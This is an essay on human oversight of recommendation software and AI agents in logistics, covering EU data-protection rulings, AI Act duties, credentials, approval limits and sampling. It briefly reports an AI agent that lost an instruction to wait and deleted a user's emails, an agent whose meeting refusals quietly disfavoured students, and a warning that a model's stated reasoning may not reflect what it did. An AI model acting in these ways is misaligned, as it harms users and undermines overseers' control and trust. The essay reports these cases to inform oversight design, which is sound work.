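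A company can use data to decide which recommendations people should review. In a study of stock orders described by Imdahl, planners changed only 3.5% of the system's recommendations, though planners in such settings may still have to review every one. She and her co-authors used past decisions to predict where a planner was likely to improve an order, and automated the rest. Their method automated more than 70% of the orders. Planners changed 5.9% of the remaining orders, but only 47% of those changes were improvements.

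Adding a supervisor may not solve the problem. *Guiding supervisors in artificial intelligence-enabled forecasting* (Khosrowabadi, Hoberg and Lee, 2025) reports two experiments in which supervisors chose between an AI forecast and a planner's revision. Their choices showed signs of overoptimism even when the researchers told them how often revisions improved forecasts overall. Success rates broken down by the direction and size of the change might be more useful, since large cuts and large increases have such different records. Supervisors used guidance more when it was more detailed, provided the success rates it gave were far apart.

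### Blame for following or changing a recommendation

A bad result is weak evidence that a person was careless in overriding a recommendation. When half of all changes do not help, many reasonable ones will turn out badly. Following a recommendation can also be reasonable and still end in a loss. In either case, it is fairer to judge the decision by what the person knew that the system did not than by the result.

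A duty manager who approves a new route for medicines, knowing that a cold store on it is down, can't excuse the decision by saying that overrides often make things worse. Studies that average the results of overrides include many made on a hunch, but this manager knew a specific fact that the software lacked.

Someone who overrides a recommendation should be able to give a reason. Suppose a manager diverts a lorry of medicines because of a report that the cold store is broken, and the load spoils in heavy traffic. If the report turns out to be false, the manager made a mistake but hardly deserves blame for acting on it. The manager would deserve more blame for diverting the load because the software "felt wrong" on a route it had always planned well. Even then, a company that had never told its managers which of their overrides helped would have given them little chance to learn.

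Responsibility also depends on the company's policy. A company that requires managers to follow its software's recommendations can't fairly blame them for doing so. It might defend the policy by showing that overrides had lost money on average, but it would then be responsible for preventing the good ones. A company that allows overrides but disciplines managers only for those that fail will lose the local knowledge that made the best overrides worthwhile.

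### Rare and severe harms

These studies measure frequent decisions with modest stakes, such as the size of a box or the number of rolls to bake. An override that prevents a disaster once in several years would hardly affect their averages. Kesavan and colleagues repeated their analysis using only the middle 98% of results to check that a few extreme cases had not produced the gain. This is a sensible check, but it would also exclude a rare, severe loss.

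Such failures have happened when nobody checked an algorithm. *Believing in Analytics* (Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca) mentions automatic pricing systems that offered a textbook for $23 million and thousands of products for £0.01. The second mistake cost many small sellers up to £100,000. Almost anyone who saw those prices would have stopped them, even a planner whose ordinary changes made forecasts slightly worse.

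A company would struggle to measure the benefit of giving duty managers real power to refuse a recommendation. Suppose one consignment in 10,000 spoils, and this power would halve that rate. By the standard formula for comparing two rates, a trial would need roughly 470,000 consignments in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Alibaba could pack that many boxes in two weeks, but a regional distributor might need years to send out as many chilled loads.

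Imdahl's method for deciding which orders to automate can help here, because it weighs the value of an improvement as well as its likelihood. It implies that review is worthwhile when:

q × p > (1 − q) × s + c

Here q is the chance that the planner improves the order, p is the value of an improvement, s is the cost when the planner does not improve it, and c is the cost of the planner's time. For a load of printer paper, p might be £60, s £30 and c £2. Review then saves money on average only if q is at least about 36%. For a load of medicines where p is £50,000 and the other costs are the same, q needs to be only about 1 in 1,560.

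If a mistaken override could also spoil the medicines, s would be £50,000 too, and the duty manager would need to be right about half the time. The safest changes are therefore ones that cost little if they prove unnecessary. One example is holding a lorry for four minutes to ring the depot, which the duty manager should be able to do without permission.

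## When the law treats an approval as a human decision

A duty manager who can hold a lorry, ring the depot and refuse a change is making a decision, while one who can only click through a list of green ticks may just be passing on the software's decision. The company's log shows a human approval either way. European courts sometimes have to distinguish between these cases, because EU law gives people extra protection from decisions that a machine makes alone.

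So far, courts and regulators have considered what the approver did and had the power to do, not just whether they clicked "approve". But most of these rules cover only decisions about people, so they matter much more to a driver who loses work because of a recommendation than to the owner of spoiled medicines.

### Article 22 of the GDPR

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, gives people the right not to be subject to certain automated decisions. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) set out three conditions for the article to apply. There must be a decision, it must be "based solely on automated processing", and it must have legal effects on the person or affect them in a similarly significant way.

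The court reads Article 22 as a ban, although the article describes a right, so a company can break it even if nobody has objected. The ban does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person has explicitly consented. When a company relies on the contract or consent exception, the person can still ask for a human to intervene, give their side and contest the result. A law that authorises such decisions must also include safeguards.

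Under guidelines from the EU's data protection authorities, last revised in 2018, a company cannot avoid the Article 22 ban by paying someone to press a button. Metikoš (2023) explains in *Leg het me nog één keer uit* that the guidelines require more than a symbolic intervention, and that it must come from someone with the authority and competence to change the decision. According to the guidelines, that person should also consider all the relevant data.

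Britain's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 sets a similar test, under which a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. The Act permits more automated decisions than the GDPR does, but only if the organisation offers safeguards.

### The SCHUFA ruling

*OQ v Land Hessen* is usually called the SCHUFA case, after the German credit agency involved. SCHUFA predicts how likely people are to repay a loan by comparing them with others who have similar characteristics. After SCHUFA gave a lender negative information about a woman known as OQ, the lender refused her a loan. She asked SCHUFA what data it held about her and told it to erase some that she said were wrong.

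SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in broad terms, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It said that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions. A vendor of rerouting software could likewise say that it only supplies recommendations and that the duty manager who approves them makes the decisions.

The court rejected this argument. It held that the term "decision" is broad enough to include calculating a score. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score led banks to refuse a loan "in almost all cases". A score with such a "determining role" was therefore itself an automated decision, even though the bank formally made the choice.

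The alternative would have left OQ without an explanation from anyone. SCHUFA would not have owed her one because it would not have made the decision, and the bank could not have given one because it didn't know how the score worked. After the ruling, the scoring could still be lawful, but only under one of the three exceptions. The German court had to decide whether German law provided one.

Verfassungsblog (2023), a legal commentary site, points out that the outcome depended on the factual finding that banks almost always followed a low score. The ruling gives much less reason to treat a recommendation as the decision when people often depart from it.

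But how often people follow a recommendation is an imperfect test. A bank officer who studied every file and agreed with SCHUFA's low scores might refuse as many loans as one who never opened a file. The court did not have to separate these cases, because it was asked about a lender that "draws strongly" on the score. A company whose staff usually agree with its software would be wise to have evidence that they also considered other information.

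The ruling also does not apply to every software vendor. SCHUFA was a *controller*, meaning it decided why and how to process people's data. A vendor that only processes data on its customer's instructions is normally a *processor*, and the customer would be responsible for the decision.

### The Uber drivers in Amsterdam

In April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal considered human reviewers more directly. A group of London drivers, supported by the App Drivers & Couriers Union, had brought three cases against the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola. They wanted to know how the companies' algorithms matched them with passengers, set fares and estimated the probability of fraud. Some had lost their Uber accounts, and the income they earned through the app, after Uber accused them of fraud.

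Uber argued that people had made those decisions. Its software looked for signs of fraud, but Uber closed an account only when two employees on its risk team agreed, according to WageIndicator's *March 2021*, a summary of the earlier lower-court ruling. In a statement quoted by TaxiPoint, Uber pointed out that the lower court had accepted that humans reviewed the decisions.

The appeal court rejected Uber's attempt to rely on a "human in the loop", according to Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023). The drivers had had no personal contact with Uber about the accusations, according to WageIndicator's summary of the appeal, *April 2023*. The risk team worked in Kraków, and Uber had not shown that its review was much more than symbolic.

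Uber required two people to agree, which seems stricter than relying on one duty manager, but the court still expected Uber to supply evidence of what the two had done. That seems fair, since a driver in London cannot know whether an employee in Kraków studied the trip records or just clicked "confirm".

The drivers did not win everything. Metikoš notes that the court refused one driver's request for information. Uber said the rulings concerned only a few British drivers who lost their accounts between 2018 and 2020 in very specific circumstances.

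The court ordered the companies to disclose the main factors in the decisions it considered automated and the relative weight of each, in enough detail for drivers to understand the reasons. The companies could withhold some details as trade secrets, but not everything. Uber was slow to comply, and in October 2023 a court found that it owed €584,000, equal to 146 days at €4,000 a day, for failing to explain its decisions about two drivers, according to WageIndicator's *October 2023* (2023).

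The Amsterdam appeal court also held that people are entitled to this information only about solely automated decisions, so a driver may learn less about the algorithm if an employee carefully reviewed the case than if nobody did. Metikoš thinks this is too narrow, because an algorithm can be crucial to a decision that a person finally makes. He prefers the approach of Austria's data protection authority, which in 2020 ordered a company to provide such information about a decision that was not fully automated.

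### The 2026 fine

On 17 August 2026, the Dutch Data Protection Authority imposed a far larger penalty on Uber, a fine of €824,990,000 over automated decisions about drivers in Europe. The case began with a 2020 complaint by a French human rights group representing more than 170 drivers. CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026), an announcement by the French data protection authority, reports that Uber had temporarily blocked drivers it suspected of fraud and blocked others temporarily or permanently because of low customer ratings. The Dutch authority found a "complete absence of human intervention" in these decisions.

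The Dutch regulator's fine against Uber for automating driver suspensions is the second-largest yet under the GDPR, according to Sterling's *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*. Uber called the fine disproportionate and said it would appeal. It says its fraud suspensions were usually brief and that it has never automated permanent deactivations, according to a Reuters report reproduced in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Netherlands data protection authority fines Uber EUR825m over automated suspensions and deactivations*.

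The fine shows how expensive a breach of Article 22 can be, but it is little help in judging a hurried approval, because the regulator believed that nobody had reviewed these decisions. In the 2023 appeal, people did take part and the dispute was about whether their involvement was real, so it is a closer comparison for the duty manager.

### What the AI Act requires of overseers

The GDPR's test of whether a human made the decision applies after the event. The EU's AI Act requires companies to arrange oversight of *high-risk* systems in advance. It divides this work between *providers* and *deployers*. A provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A deployer uses an AI system under its own authority for professional purposes. In the rerouting example, the vendor is the provider and the distribution company is the deployer.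 A company that builds a system for its own use can be both.

*AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) points out that the Act has no separate category for AI agents. An agent that carries out a whole task is an AI system like any other, and whether it is high-risk depends on what it is used for.

Article 14 requires the provider to design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. They must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, notice when it behaves unexpectedly, and interpret its output correctly. They must also be able to ignore or reverse an output and stop the system safely. The provider can build these safeguards into the software, specify measures for the deployer to take, or do both.

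The article also names automation bias and requires that overseers be able to stay aware of this possible tendency to rely too much on the system, especially when it makes recommendations. This is one of its weaker requirements, because knowing about the bias does little to prevent it.

Article 26 requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority", and to give them the support they need. A manager might lack training if they understand depots but not the software, or lack authority if they must ask permission to delay a lorry. The deployer must also follow the provider's instructions, monitor how the system performs, and make sure any input data it controls are relevant and sufficiently representative for the system's purpose.

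The Act does not set a minimum time for each decision. A fixed number would make little sense, because thirty seconds might be plenty for one kind of recommendation and too short for another, but its absence leaves companies with a vague requirement. Technical standards should eventually add detail. When Nannini and colleagues wrote in April 2026, the standard on human oversight was still a draft, and the EU's AI Office had published no guidance specifically on agents.

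They also conclude that a high-risk agent cannot currently meet the Act's requirements if its behaviour drifts in ways that nobody can trace. The routing system that gradually learned to ignore fault reports would have this problem if it were high-risk.

### Which logistics systems are high-risk

Most aren't. Annex III of the Act lists high-risk uses, and two matter most in logistics.

The first is managing workers. It includes systems intended for recruiting people, deciding on promotion or dismissal, monitoring and evaluating performance, and allocating tasks "based on individual behaviour or personal traits or characteristics". Software that gives the best shifts to the fastest workers would fall within this last category, but warehouse software that sends the nearest worker to a shelf probably would not. Amazon managers complained that the company's staffing software ignored differences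 in workers' abilities. If they were right, ignoring those differences would make the software less likely to count as high-risk in Europe.

The second is critical infrastructure. Annex III covers safety components used in managing road traffic, critical digital infrastructure, and supplies of water, gas, heating and electricity. Software that closes a motorway tunnel when it detects smoke might qualify. A distribution company is not managing road traffic when it chooses which motorway its lorries take.

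Ordinary routing and stock recommendations therefore generally fall outside the high-risk rules, even when a mistake could be expensive. Some may fall outside the Act altogether. Under the Act's definition, an AI system must infer from its inputs how to produce an output, and the European Commission's guidelines exclude some conventional optimisation software.

A company can change a system's legal status by using it for a new purpose. If the distribution company adapted its routing software to decide which drivers get work, based on how often they had been late, the software could become high-risk. The company might then take on the provider's duties as well as the deployer's, because it had changed the system's intended purpose.

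Adding an approver doesn't necessarily take a system out of the high-risk category. The Act exempts some listed systems that do not materially influence decisions, such as those that perform only a preparatory task, but it never exempts systems that profile people. Scoring drivers' reliability is profiling, so a carrier whose software does this could not claim the exemption by saying that the software only prepared a list for a dispatcher to approve.

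None of these high-risk duties applies yet. They were due to begin in August 2026 for the uses in Annex III, but a law that took effect in July postponed them to 2 December 2027. For AI in products that EU safety law already regulates, the date is now 2 August 2028.

### The Platform Work Directive

The EU's Platform Work Directive gives further protection to drivers who find work through an app. It covers digital labour platforms, which use automated systems to organise paid work that customers request. Most of its rules on these systems protect self-employed people as well as employees.

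The directive applies to decisions that a system takes *or supports*, so adding an approver does not take a decision outside the rules. This avoids much of the argument over the word "solely" in Article 22.

Platforms must have enough people to oversee the effects of their automated decisions, and must evaluate those effects with workers' representatives at least every two years. As under the AI Act, these people need competence, training and authority, but here the authority explicitly includes the power to override a decision. The platform may not dismiss or discipline them for using that power, a protection that would have helped NaviHealth's case managers.

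A human must take any decision to restrict, suspend or end a person's account, or any other decision that harms them as much. The platform must give written reasons by the day such a decision takes effect. Workers can also ask for an explanation of other automated decisions that significantly affect them, and discuss it with a contact person. If they ask for a review, the platform must reply in writing within two weeks.

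The directive does not specify how closely a person must look at a case before the decision counts as theirs. A platform may therefore claim that a human made the decision even if two employees spent only a few seconds each on a fraud alert. The Amsterdam ruling would be useful in arguing against that claim, though it concerned a different law.

EU countries had until 2 December 2026 to write the directive into national law. Drivers generally cannot enforce a directive against a private company, so a driver's rights against a platform depend on whether and how their country has done this.

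### Whether mandatory oversight protects the overseer

Critics worry that legally requiring human oversight will create more people to blame. *Humans in the Loop* (2023), by the American legal scholars Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price, includes allocating liability among the reasons for putting a person into an automated process. If the law required an overseer who served that purpose but had little control over the process, that person would be a moral crumple zone.

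The wording of Article 26 could make this worse. To comply, a company will probably record that its duty manager is competent, trained and authorised to stop the system. If the manager then misses an error that nobody could have found in thirty seconds, the company can use that record as proof that the manager should have found it.

The AI Act places these oversight duties on providers and deployers, which are usually organisations. An employee who oversees a system for a company is neither. If the company assigns the job to someone without enough training or authority, the company has broken the law and can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (or lower, for a small firm). The GDPR also puts the responsibility on the controller, and the fine in August went to Uber rather than to its risk team.

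This answers the criticism as far as regulators' fines are concerned. It helps less when an overseer's own employer blames them, because the AI Act, unlike the directive, does not protect overseers from dismissal. National law still decides whether an employee is personally liable for carelessness. The Commission proposed separate EU rules on liability for AI but later withdrew them.

The duties can offer some help to an overseer who is blamed for a loss. If Article 26 applied to the rerouting system, the duty manager could ask what training the company had provided, why the screen hid the age of the records, and who had judged two hours to be enough. If the company could not answer, it would find it harder to call the loss an individual's mistake.

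### Applying the rules to the spoiled medicines

None of these rules applies to the rerouting example, whether or not the duty manager really made the decision. Article 22 of the GDPR does not protect the owner of the medicines, because the decision was about a consignment and did not evaluate a person. The software chose depots by location and cold storage, so it was neither managing workers by their behaviour nor controlling a safety component of the road network. The Platform Work Directive covers people who work, and the medicines' owner is a customer.

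The owner would therefore rely on contract and negligence, where the quality of the approval matters only as evidence of the company's care.

The rules could apply to other effects of the same run. If the software assigned the long detours based on how often each driver had refused one before, it would be allocating work according to individual behaviour, and the drivers would have protections that the owner of the medicines lacks.

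### Applying the rules to a driver denied work

Suppose instead that the carrier uses an app to offer loads to 150 self-employed drivers. The software gives each driver a reliability score, and each morning a dispatcher approves the whole list in five minutes, or two seconds per driver. One driver arrives late twice because of the closed motorway. Her score drops, and she gets no offers for three weeks.

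She has a strong claim under Article 22 if losing the work affected her significantly. Missing one load might not be enough, but three weeks without income probably would be. The dispatcher's two-second approval looks at least as symbolic as the review by Uber's risk team. If an outside company calculated the score for its own purposes and the carrier almost always followed it, the SCHUFA ruling suggests that the score itself could be the automated decision.

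The carrier might answer that it needs automation to perform its contract with her. It would have to show that automation was necessary and not merely cheaper, and she would still have the right to ask for human intervention and give her side. Dutch judges may soon have to consider a similar dispute. WIE International, a foundation acting for drivers, brought a collective claim in 2026 alleging that Uber breaches Article 22 by setting drivers' pay and allocating rides without human intervention. No court has yet ruled on the claim.

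From December 2027, the AI Act's high-risk rules would apply to the carrier's software. The carrier would have to assign a capable person to oversee the software and tell drivers it was using it. Under Article 86, the driver could demand an explanation of the system's role in a decision that significantly harmed her, even if a person had made the final choice. That would fill much of the gap Metikoš identified in 2023, when the draft Act contained no such right.

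The Platform Work Directive would help her sooner, if her country has adopted it and the carrier's app counts as a digital labour platform. An app that uses software to offer loads to self-employed drivers probably counts, while a traditional haulier that plans its own employees' shifts may not. She could ask for an explanation and a review, and could argue that a human should have made the decision because three weeks without offers was as harmful as a suspension.

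The carrier would have to answer these claims, and the vendor would have its own duties under the AI Act if it supplied the scoring system. The dispatcher would owe the driver nothing under any of the three laws, but is best placed to put things right, because anyone who opened the driver's record with permission to change it could see that both late deliveries happened on the night of the storm.

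## What records and limits on authority can establish

A dispatcher can correct a driver's score only if the carrier kept the dates and times of the late deliveries. Records like these help people work out afterwards who did what and what they knew. A company can also settle part of the question of responsibility in advance by deciding who may run the software, who may approve its results, and what it may do without approval. But records leave out what people were thinking, and rules guard only against dangers that someone foresaw.

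### What a run record should contain

Suppose the distribution company's log records only that the duty manager approved change 137 at 18:47. An investigator would then have someone to blame without knowing what happened. A useful run record needs at least eight fields, shown here with invented entries for the medicines.

| Field | Entry for the medicines | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Who or what started the run | The planner, by hand, at 18:00 | An old alert rule would point to someone else |
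| Whose credentials the system used | Its own, on behalf of the planner | Separates the planner's actions from the software's |
| The data and their age | Cold store "working", last confirmed at 04:00 | Shows where the false information came from |
| System version and settings | Version 8.2, punctuality ranked above fuel | Lets someone repeat the run |
| Recommendation and alternatives | Depot B; second choice Depot D, 40 minutes further | Shows whether a better choice existed |
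| What the approver saw, and for how long | A green tick with no date, for 31 seconds | Shows what the approver could have noticed |
| Any change to the recommendation | None | Separates the software's choice from a person's |
| Who could stop execution | The duty manager until 20:00, then the carrier's control room | Shows who could still have acted once the fault came to light |

The age of the data is easy to get wrong. If the software copies the depot's record every ten minutes and stamps each copy with the current time, a status from four in the morning will look recent all day. The company should keep three timestamps: when a person or sensor last reported on the cold store, when the company's own record last changed, and when the software read it. The investigator can then tell where the delay arose.

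Out-of-date information caused a similar problem at Cyber Sierra, a Singapore company whose AI system fills in security questionnaires. The system gave inaccurate answers when it used expired documents, according to the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA). Cyber Sierra added version and expiry dates to its documents. Such dates can help an investigator, but here they were also meant to make the system use only current documents.

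With the version, settings and original data, the investigator can run the system again with one fact changed. If it picks Depot D once the data lists Depot B's cold store as broken, the outdated data explains the original choice. If it still picks Depot B, the software has a worse problem than outdated data. The record of the decision shouldn't rely on the system's own explanation, because IMDA warns that an AI model's written reasoning may not faithfully explain what it did.

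The company also needs a copy of the screen as it looked when the duty manager approved the recommendation. Someone who opens the same line a week later may see a red warning that wasn't there at the time and assume that the manager ignored it.

### Identifying an agent and its authority

The credentials field is misleading if an agent uses an employee's login, since other systems then log the agent's actions as the employee's. A *delegated credential* avoids this by naming both the agent and the person it acts for. It also lists what the agent may do and expires at a set time. The planner could use one to let the rerouting system read depot records and propose routes for tonight's loads until eight o'clock, but not send instructions to the carrier. If the system tried to send instructions, the carrier's computers would reject them and log the attempt under the system's name.

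IMDA recommends giving every agent a unique identity, tied to a person, a department or a supervising agent, and keeping a central list of agents. A person should not be able to give an agent more power than they have. But IMDA acknowledges that current systems, which are usually designed for a single user with fixed permissions, have trouble when an agent works for several people with different permissions or creates further agents to do parts of the job.

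The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is considering how to apply existing identity standards to agents. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a draft concept paper from February, sets out a possible project. It drew more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), the description of a conference talk by one of the paper's co-authors. In a later post based on the comments, NIST observed that many of the problems with agents have troubled identity management for decades. That is mildly encouraging, because companies can start with methods they already know, such as narrow permissions that expire.

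Good credentials establish which agent acted and who gave it the power to act, but not whether that person understood what the agent might do. The permissions are still useful evidence, since a careful planner would have given the system access only to tonight's loads.

### Separation of duties, standing limits and escalation

*Separation of duties* means that nobody may both start a run and approve its results. Many companies likewise stop the employee who enters an invoice from paying it. A planner who reviews their own run might overlook the same thing twice, or be reluctant to admit that the run was badly set up. The rule would have stopped the AWS engineer from approving Kiro's work alone.

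The rule has to cover software too, because an agent with access to both the planner's and the duty manager's logins could approve its own proposals. The rule also requires two people, so a haulier with only one person on the night shift can't follow it. Such a company could limit what that person can approve alone to small or easily reversed changes, and have someone else review them in the morning.

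Separating the two jobs can also lose information. The planner may know that someone at one depot sounded unsure on the phone, while the duty manager may see only the finished list. A short note from the planner on what the run left out and what seemed doubtful would help.

A *standing limit* is a fixed rule on what a system may do without anyone's approval. IMDA describes one at Terminal 3, a Hong Kong company that sells secure data processing and uses an agent to run its own payroll. Before each monthly run, the human resources director issues an authorisation specifying which employees' records the agent may use, which expenses it may accept and the most it may transfer. Secure hardware blocks anything outside those terms and logs the attempt. IMDA generally prefers this kind of control to a written instruction telling an agent what to avoid. Written instructions can fail, as one did with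 the AI agent that lost its user's instruction to wait and began deleting her emails.

Anything outside a standing limit needs *escalation*, which means passing the decision to someone with the time, information and authority to make it. IMDA suggests requiring approval for high-stakes actions, irreversible actions, unusual behaviour, and anything else users choose. One of its examples of unusual behaviour is a delivery route twice as long as the median. This test would work well on an ordinary day, but many sensible routes are unusually long when a motorway closes. Nearly every decision could then go to the duty manager, so the rerouting company would do better to compare each route with the alternatives available that night.

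Companies also have to decide what a system should do when it can't reach a supervisor. IMDA suggests that it refuse to act. That is usually safe for a payment, which can wait until morning, but refusing to reroute a lorry may leave it heading for a closed motorway. For medicines that haven't left yet, a safer default would be to keep them in the cold store.

### Anticipatory oversight

In *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) describe anticipatory oversight, which includes setting limits before a run. They argue that approving every action defeats the purpose of using an agent, while looking only at overall patterns may reveal a harm too late to prevent it. They therefore argue that people should also decide in advance how the agent should act, inspect what it did afterwards, and revise their instructions before the next run.

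A *normative agenda* is a set of instructions that gives an AI agent its purposes, the limits of its authority, what it should weigh when the rules don't settle a case, and when it must hand a decision back to a person. In the rerouting company's agenda, the purpose might be to keep goods moving and usable. The system would be allowed to choose any approved depot but not to rely on a cold-store record more than an hour old. If it had to delay something, it should delay printer paper before medicines, and if no confirmed cold store was within reach, it would have to ask the duty manager.

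The main example in the paper is an agent that handles a research leader's messages. Each refusal of a meeting is reasonable, but over a week the agent turns away a disproportionate number of students, who tend to ask at short notice. Nobody would notice this from a single refusal. Rerouting software could similarly give the worst detours to the same small carrier every time, with a sensible reason for each.

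Baum and colleagues also say that, under *strict moral answerability*, the person who set the agenda owes an explanation for any harm that their role required them to guard against, even if they did nothing wrong. They are open to blame only if they can neither justify the agenda nor show that they had a good excuse for a gap in it.

The philosopher David Shoemaker objects that people can't answer for a harm they had no opportunity to avoid. Kiener's reply, developed in earlier work, is that they could have taken precautions beforehand against that kind of harm. This is convincing as long as answering means explaining. A process owner may not have foreseen that a particular cold store would fail, but knew that cold stores do fail, so it's fair to ask what precautions they took.

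The paper also assigns responsibility according to where the failure occurred. The person who set the agenda should answer for it if the agenda was incomplete or they never inspected the results. The provider should answer if its software could not carry out the agenda or did not follow it. For example, a process owner would be responsible for forgetting to limit the age of records, but the provider would be responsible if its software ignored that limit. Both can be fully responsible for the same loss, because one party's responsibility does not reduce the other's.

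Baum and colleagues' account covers only one person supervising one or more agents. They say it needs further work before it covers oversight shared by several people or carried out by an institution. A distribution company has both complications, so it would have to write down who sets which part of the agenda. According to IMDA, the accounting firm PwC does something similar for an AI system that drafts its internal reports. A "use case owner" remains accountable for responsible use and for ensuring proper human oversight. One team advises on risk, another builds and monitors the system, and specialists check each draft.

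### Redesigning the rerouting run

The rerouting company could use these ideas to give the duty manager fewer decisions and more time for each. Before the next storm, it names a process owner, who sorts changes by how hard they are to reverse. The 40 hardest to reverse go to the duty manager, who has two hours, or three minutes for each. The other 200 go ahead automatically if they stay within the owner's limits.

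The 40 would include medicines, other chilled food and any load that has to cross by ferry. The 200 would be goods such as printer paper, which someone can send on the next day if they reach the wrong depot. The limits on the 200 might exclude any route that exceeds a driver's legal hours, any depot record over an hour old and any depot without enough room. Since the software would now instruct the carrier directly, it would also need its own narrow credentials.

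In the original run, the manager caught one of the five errors on average, because a thirty-second check caught 20% of them. Suppose, again for illustration, that a three-minute check catches 60%. If three of the five errors are among the 40 changes, the manager catches 1.8 on average. If only one is, the manager catches 0.6 on average, fewer than in the original run.

The gain therefore depends on how well the owner sorts the changes. If the owner picked 40 changes at random, those changes would contain 0.83 errors on average, and the manager would catch 0.5. To match the old arrangement, the 40 changes must contain 1.67 errors on average, twice as many as a random selection. That may be hard, because a change that is difficult to reverse isn't necessarily more likely to be wrong.

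But an error count gives a late box of paper the same weight as a spoiled consignment of medicines. Suppose the medicines are worth £50,000 and each of the other four errors costs £60. The old check prevented about £10,000 of losses on average. If the medicines are the only error among the 40, the new check catches fewer errors but prevents £30,000 of losses on average. Sorting by reversibility is therefore worthwhile even if it catches fewer errors.

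The automatic limits may also catch some errors. If the depot last reported on its cold store fourteen hours ago, the software could refuse to send any chilled goods there, and the duty manager would never see the bad proposal. This works only if the company correctly records the time of the depot's report.

Three minutes is also not enough for a four-minute phone call, but one call can cover every chilled load going to the same depot. If eight depots have cold stores, calling them all would still leave the manager a little over two minutes for each of the 40 changes.

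The sorting could fail in less obvious ways. If the stock system lists the medicines as general supplies with no storage temperature, they may end up among the 200. The owner could prevent this by treating any medical load without a listed temperature as chilled. A bad storm might also produce 70 changes that are hard to reverse, and reviewing them all in two hours would give the manager about 1.7 minutes for each. The owner needs a rule for this, such as calling in a second approver when the number of these changes reaches 41.

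### How responsibility moves to the process owner

Under the redesign, the process owner in effect approves the 200 changes as a group, weeks in advance, by deciding which kinds of change are safe to make automatically. If a load of printer paper goes astray because of a change within those limits, the owner should explain why the limits allowed it, since the duty manager had no part in the decision.

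The duty manager becomes more responsible for the other 40, because a manager with three minutes, a list of alternatives and the age of each record can no longer say there was no time to look. The planner is still responsible for what went into the run, and the vendor for software that doesn't apply the limits.

The owner has weeks to decide on the limits, while a manager approving a route has seconds, and can test them on the company's last ten storms before using them. Baum and colleagues similarly suggest trying out draft agendas on simulated runs. The owner might still approve the limits as carelessly as a tired manager approves a route, but an owner who skipped such a test would have little excuse for missing a problem it would have revealed.

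The process owner, like the owner of a scheduled run, needs real power. Here that means the authority to change the limits and stop the software, and the money to pay for a second approver. If the owner lacks either, whoever refused it is responsible.

### Samples and planted errors

The company can check the 200 automatic changes by reviewing a sample the next day. Dayos, another company in Singapore's framework, does this with support tickets. An agent handles the simplest 60%, such as password resets, without an engineer, and a reviewer audits a sample every two weeks. An engineer must approve the agent's proposals for the next 30%, and the agent doesn't handle the riskiest 10%. IMDA notes that Dayos can correct mistakes in the first group without lasting damage because all of those actions are reversible.

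A small sample will miss most individual errors. If two of the 200 changes are wrong and the company checks 20 at random, it has a 19% chance of catching at least one. Over ten similar runs, the chance rises to about 88%. Sampling can therefore find recurring faults, but it can't protect tonight's load. Someone other than the process owner should choose the sample, since the owner benefits if the limits look sound.

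A company can justify giving a system more freedom as the system proves reliable, while keeping human decisions for actions that are risky, sensitive or hard to undo. This approach is known as *graduated autonomy*. But a clean record is limited evidence of reliability. After 300 correct changes in a row, the system's true error rate could still be about 1%, and if all 300 were made on calm nights, they show little about how it performs in storms.

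The company needs samples to test the software and planted errors to test the approvers, because the usual signs of careless approval are ambiguous. IMDA suggests tracking how often people override an agent and how quickly they respond, since few overrides or fast responses may indicate rubber-stamping. But in the original run, even a perfect duty manager would have rejected very few changes, and the company itself had set the thirty-second pace.

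Planted errors give a clearer answer if there are enough of them. If managers catch 12 of 20, the measured rate is 60%, but the true rate could plausibly be from about 40% to 80%. With 100 planted errors, the range narrows to roughly 50% to 70%. No manager could review that many in one session, so the company would have to combine results from several managers and months. It would also have to make sure the software blocks every planted error before it reaches a driver.

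The process owner's limits need the same kind of test. In a copy of the system, someone could mark a cold store's record as fourteen hours old and see whether the software still sends medicines there.

### A click is not a judgement

Even a detailed log can't show that someone thought about a decision. It may show that the line about the medicines was open for three minutes, but the duty manager may have been getting coffee. Baum and colleagues accept a similar objection to their own proposal. A company can write an agenda and hold regular inspections to satisfy a regulator without changing anything it does, and the paperwork creates an illusion of control. They argue that their account makes this pretence easier to spot, but they don't claim to prevent it.

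One remedy is to ask approvers for information they can get only by checking. IMDA suggests that people give a written reason before approving or rejecting a high-risk action, but if the form just asks for a "reason", approvers will soon write "looks fine" by habit. It would be better to ask who confirmed that the cold store was working, and when, because an investigator can compare the answer with the phone records. The company should ask this only for the riskiest loads, so that typing answers doesn't use up the time for checking.

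Such answers, together with tests using planted errors, can be strong evidence that approvers usually exercise judgement, but they can't prove that the duty manager did so on line 137. An investigator should say so instead of treating the approval as proof of care or carelessness.

### Approvals that never show the combined result

The duty manager could check each of the 40 changes properly and still approve a bad plan. Suppose 30 of them send a lorry to the same depot, which has room for 20. Each change is sensible alone, and its line on the screen doesn't show the other 29. The eight fields would record every approval accurately but wouldn't show that anyone had missed the problem.

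The company can fix part of this by showing totals, such as the number of lorries arriving at each depot per hour, before it asks for approval. Its limits should apply to totals too. A rule that allows ten lorries per run to a depot won't help if three planners start separate runs on the same evening.

Some patterns, like the agent's refusals to meet students, appear only over weeks. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) distinguish real-time oversight of individual outputs from systemic oversight, in which people look at results over time and change the system or how staff use it. At the distribution company, the duty manager would handle real-time oversight and the process owner would handle systemic oversight. If one small carrier gets the worst detours for a month, the process owner should have noticed, since the duty manager sees only one night at a time.

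### Records that shift blame downwards

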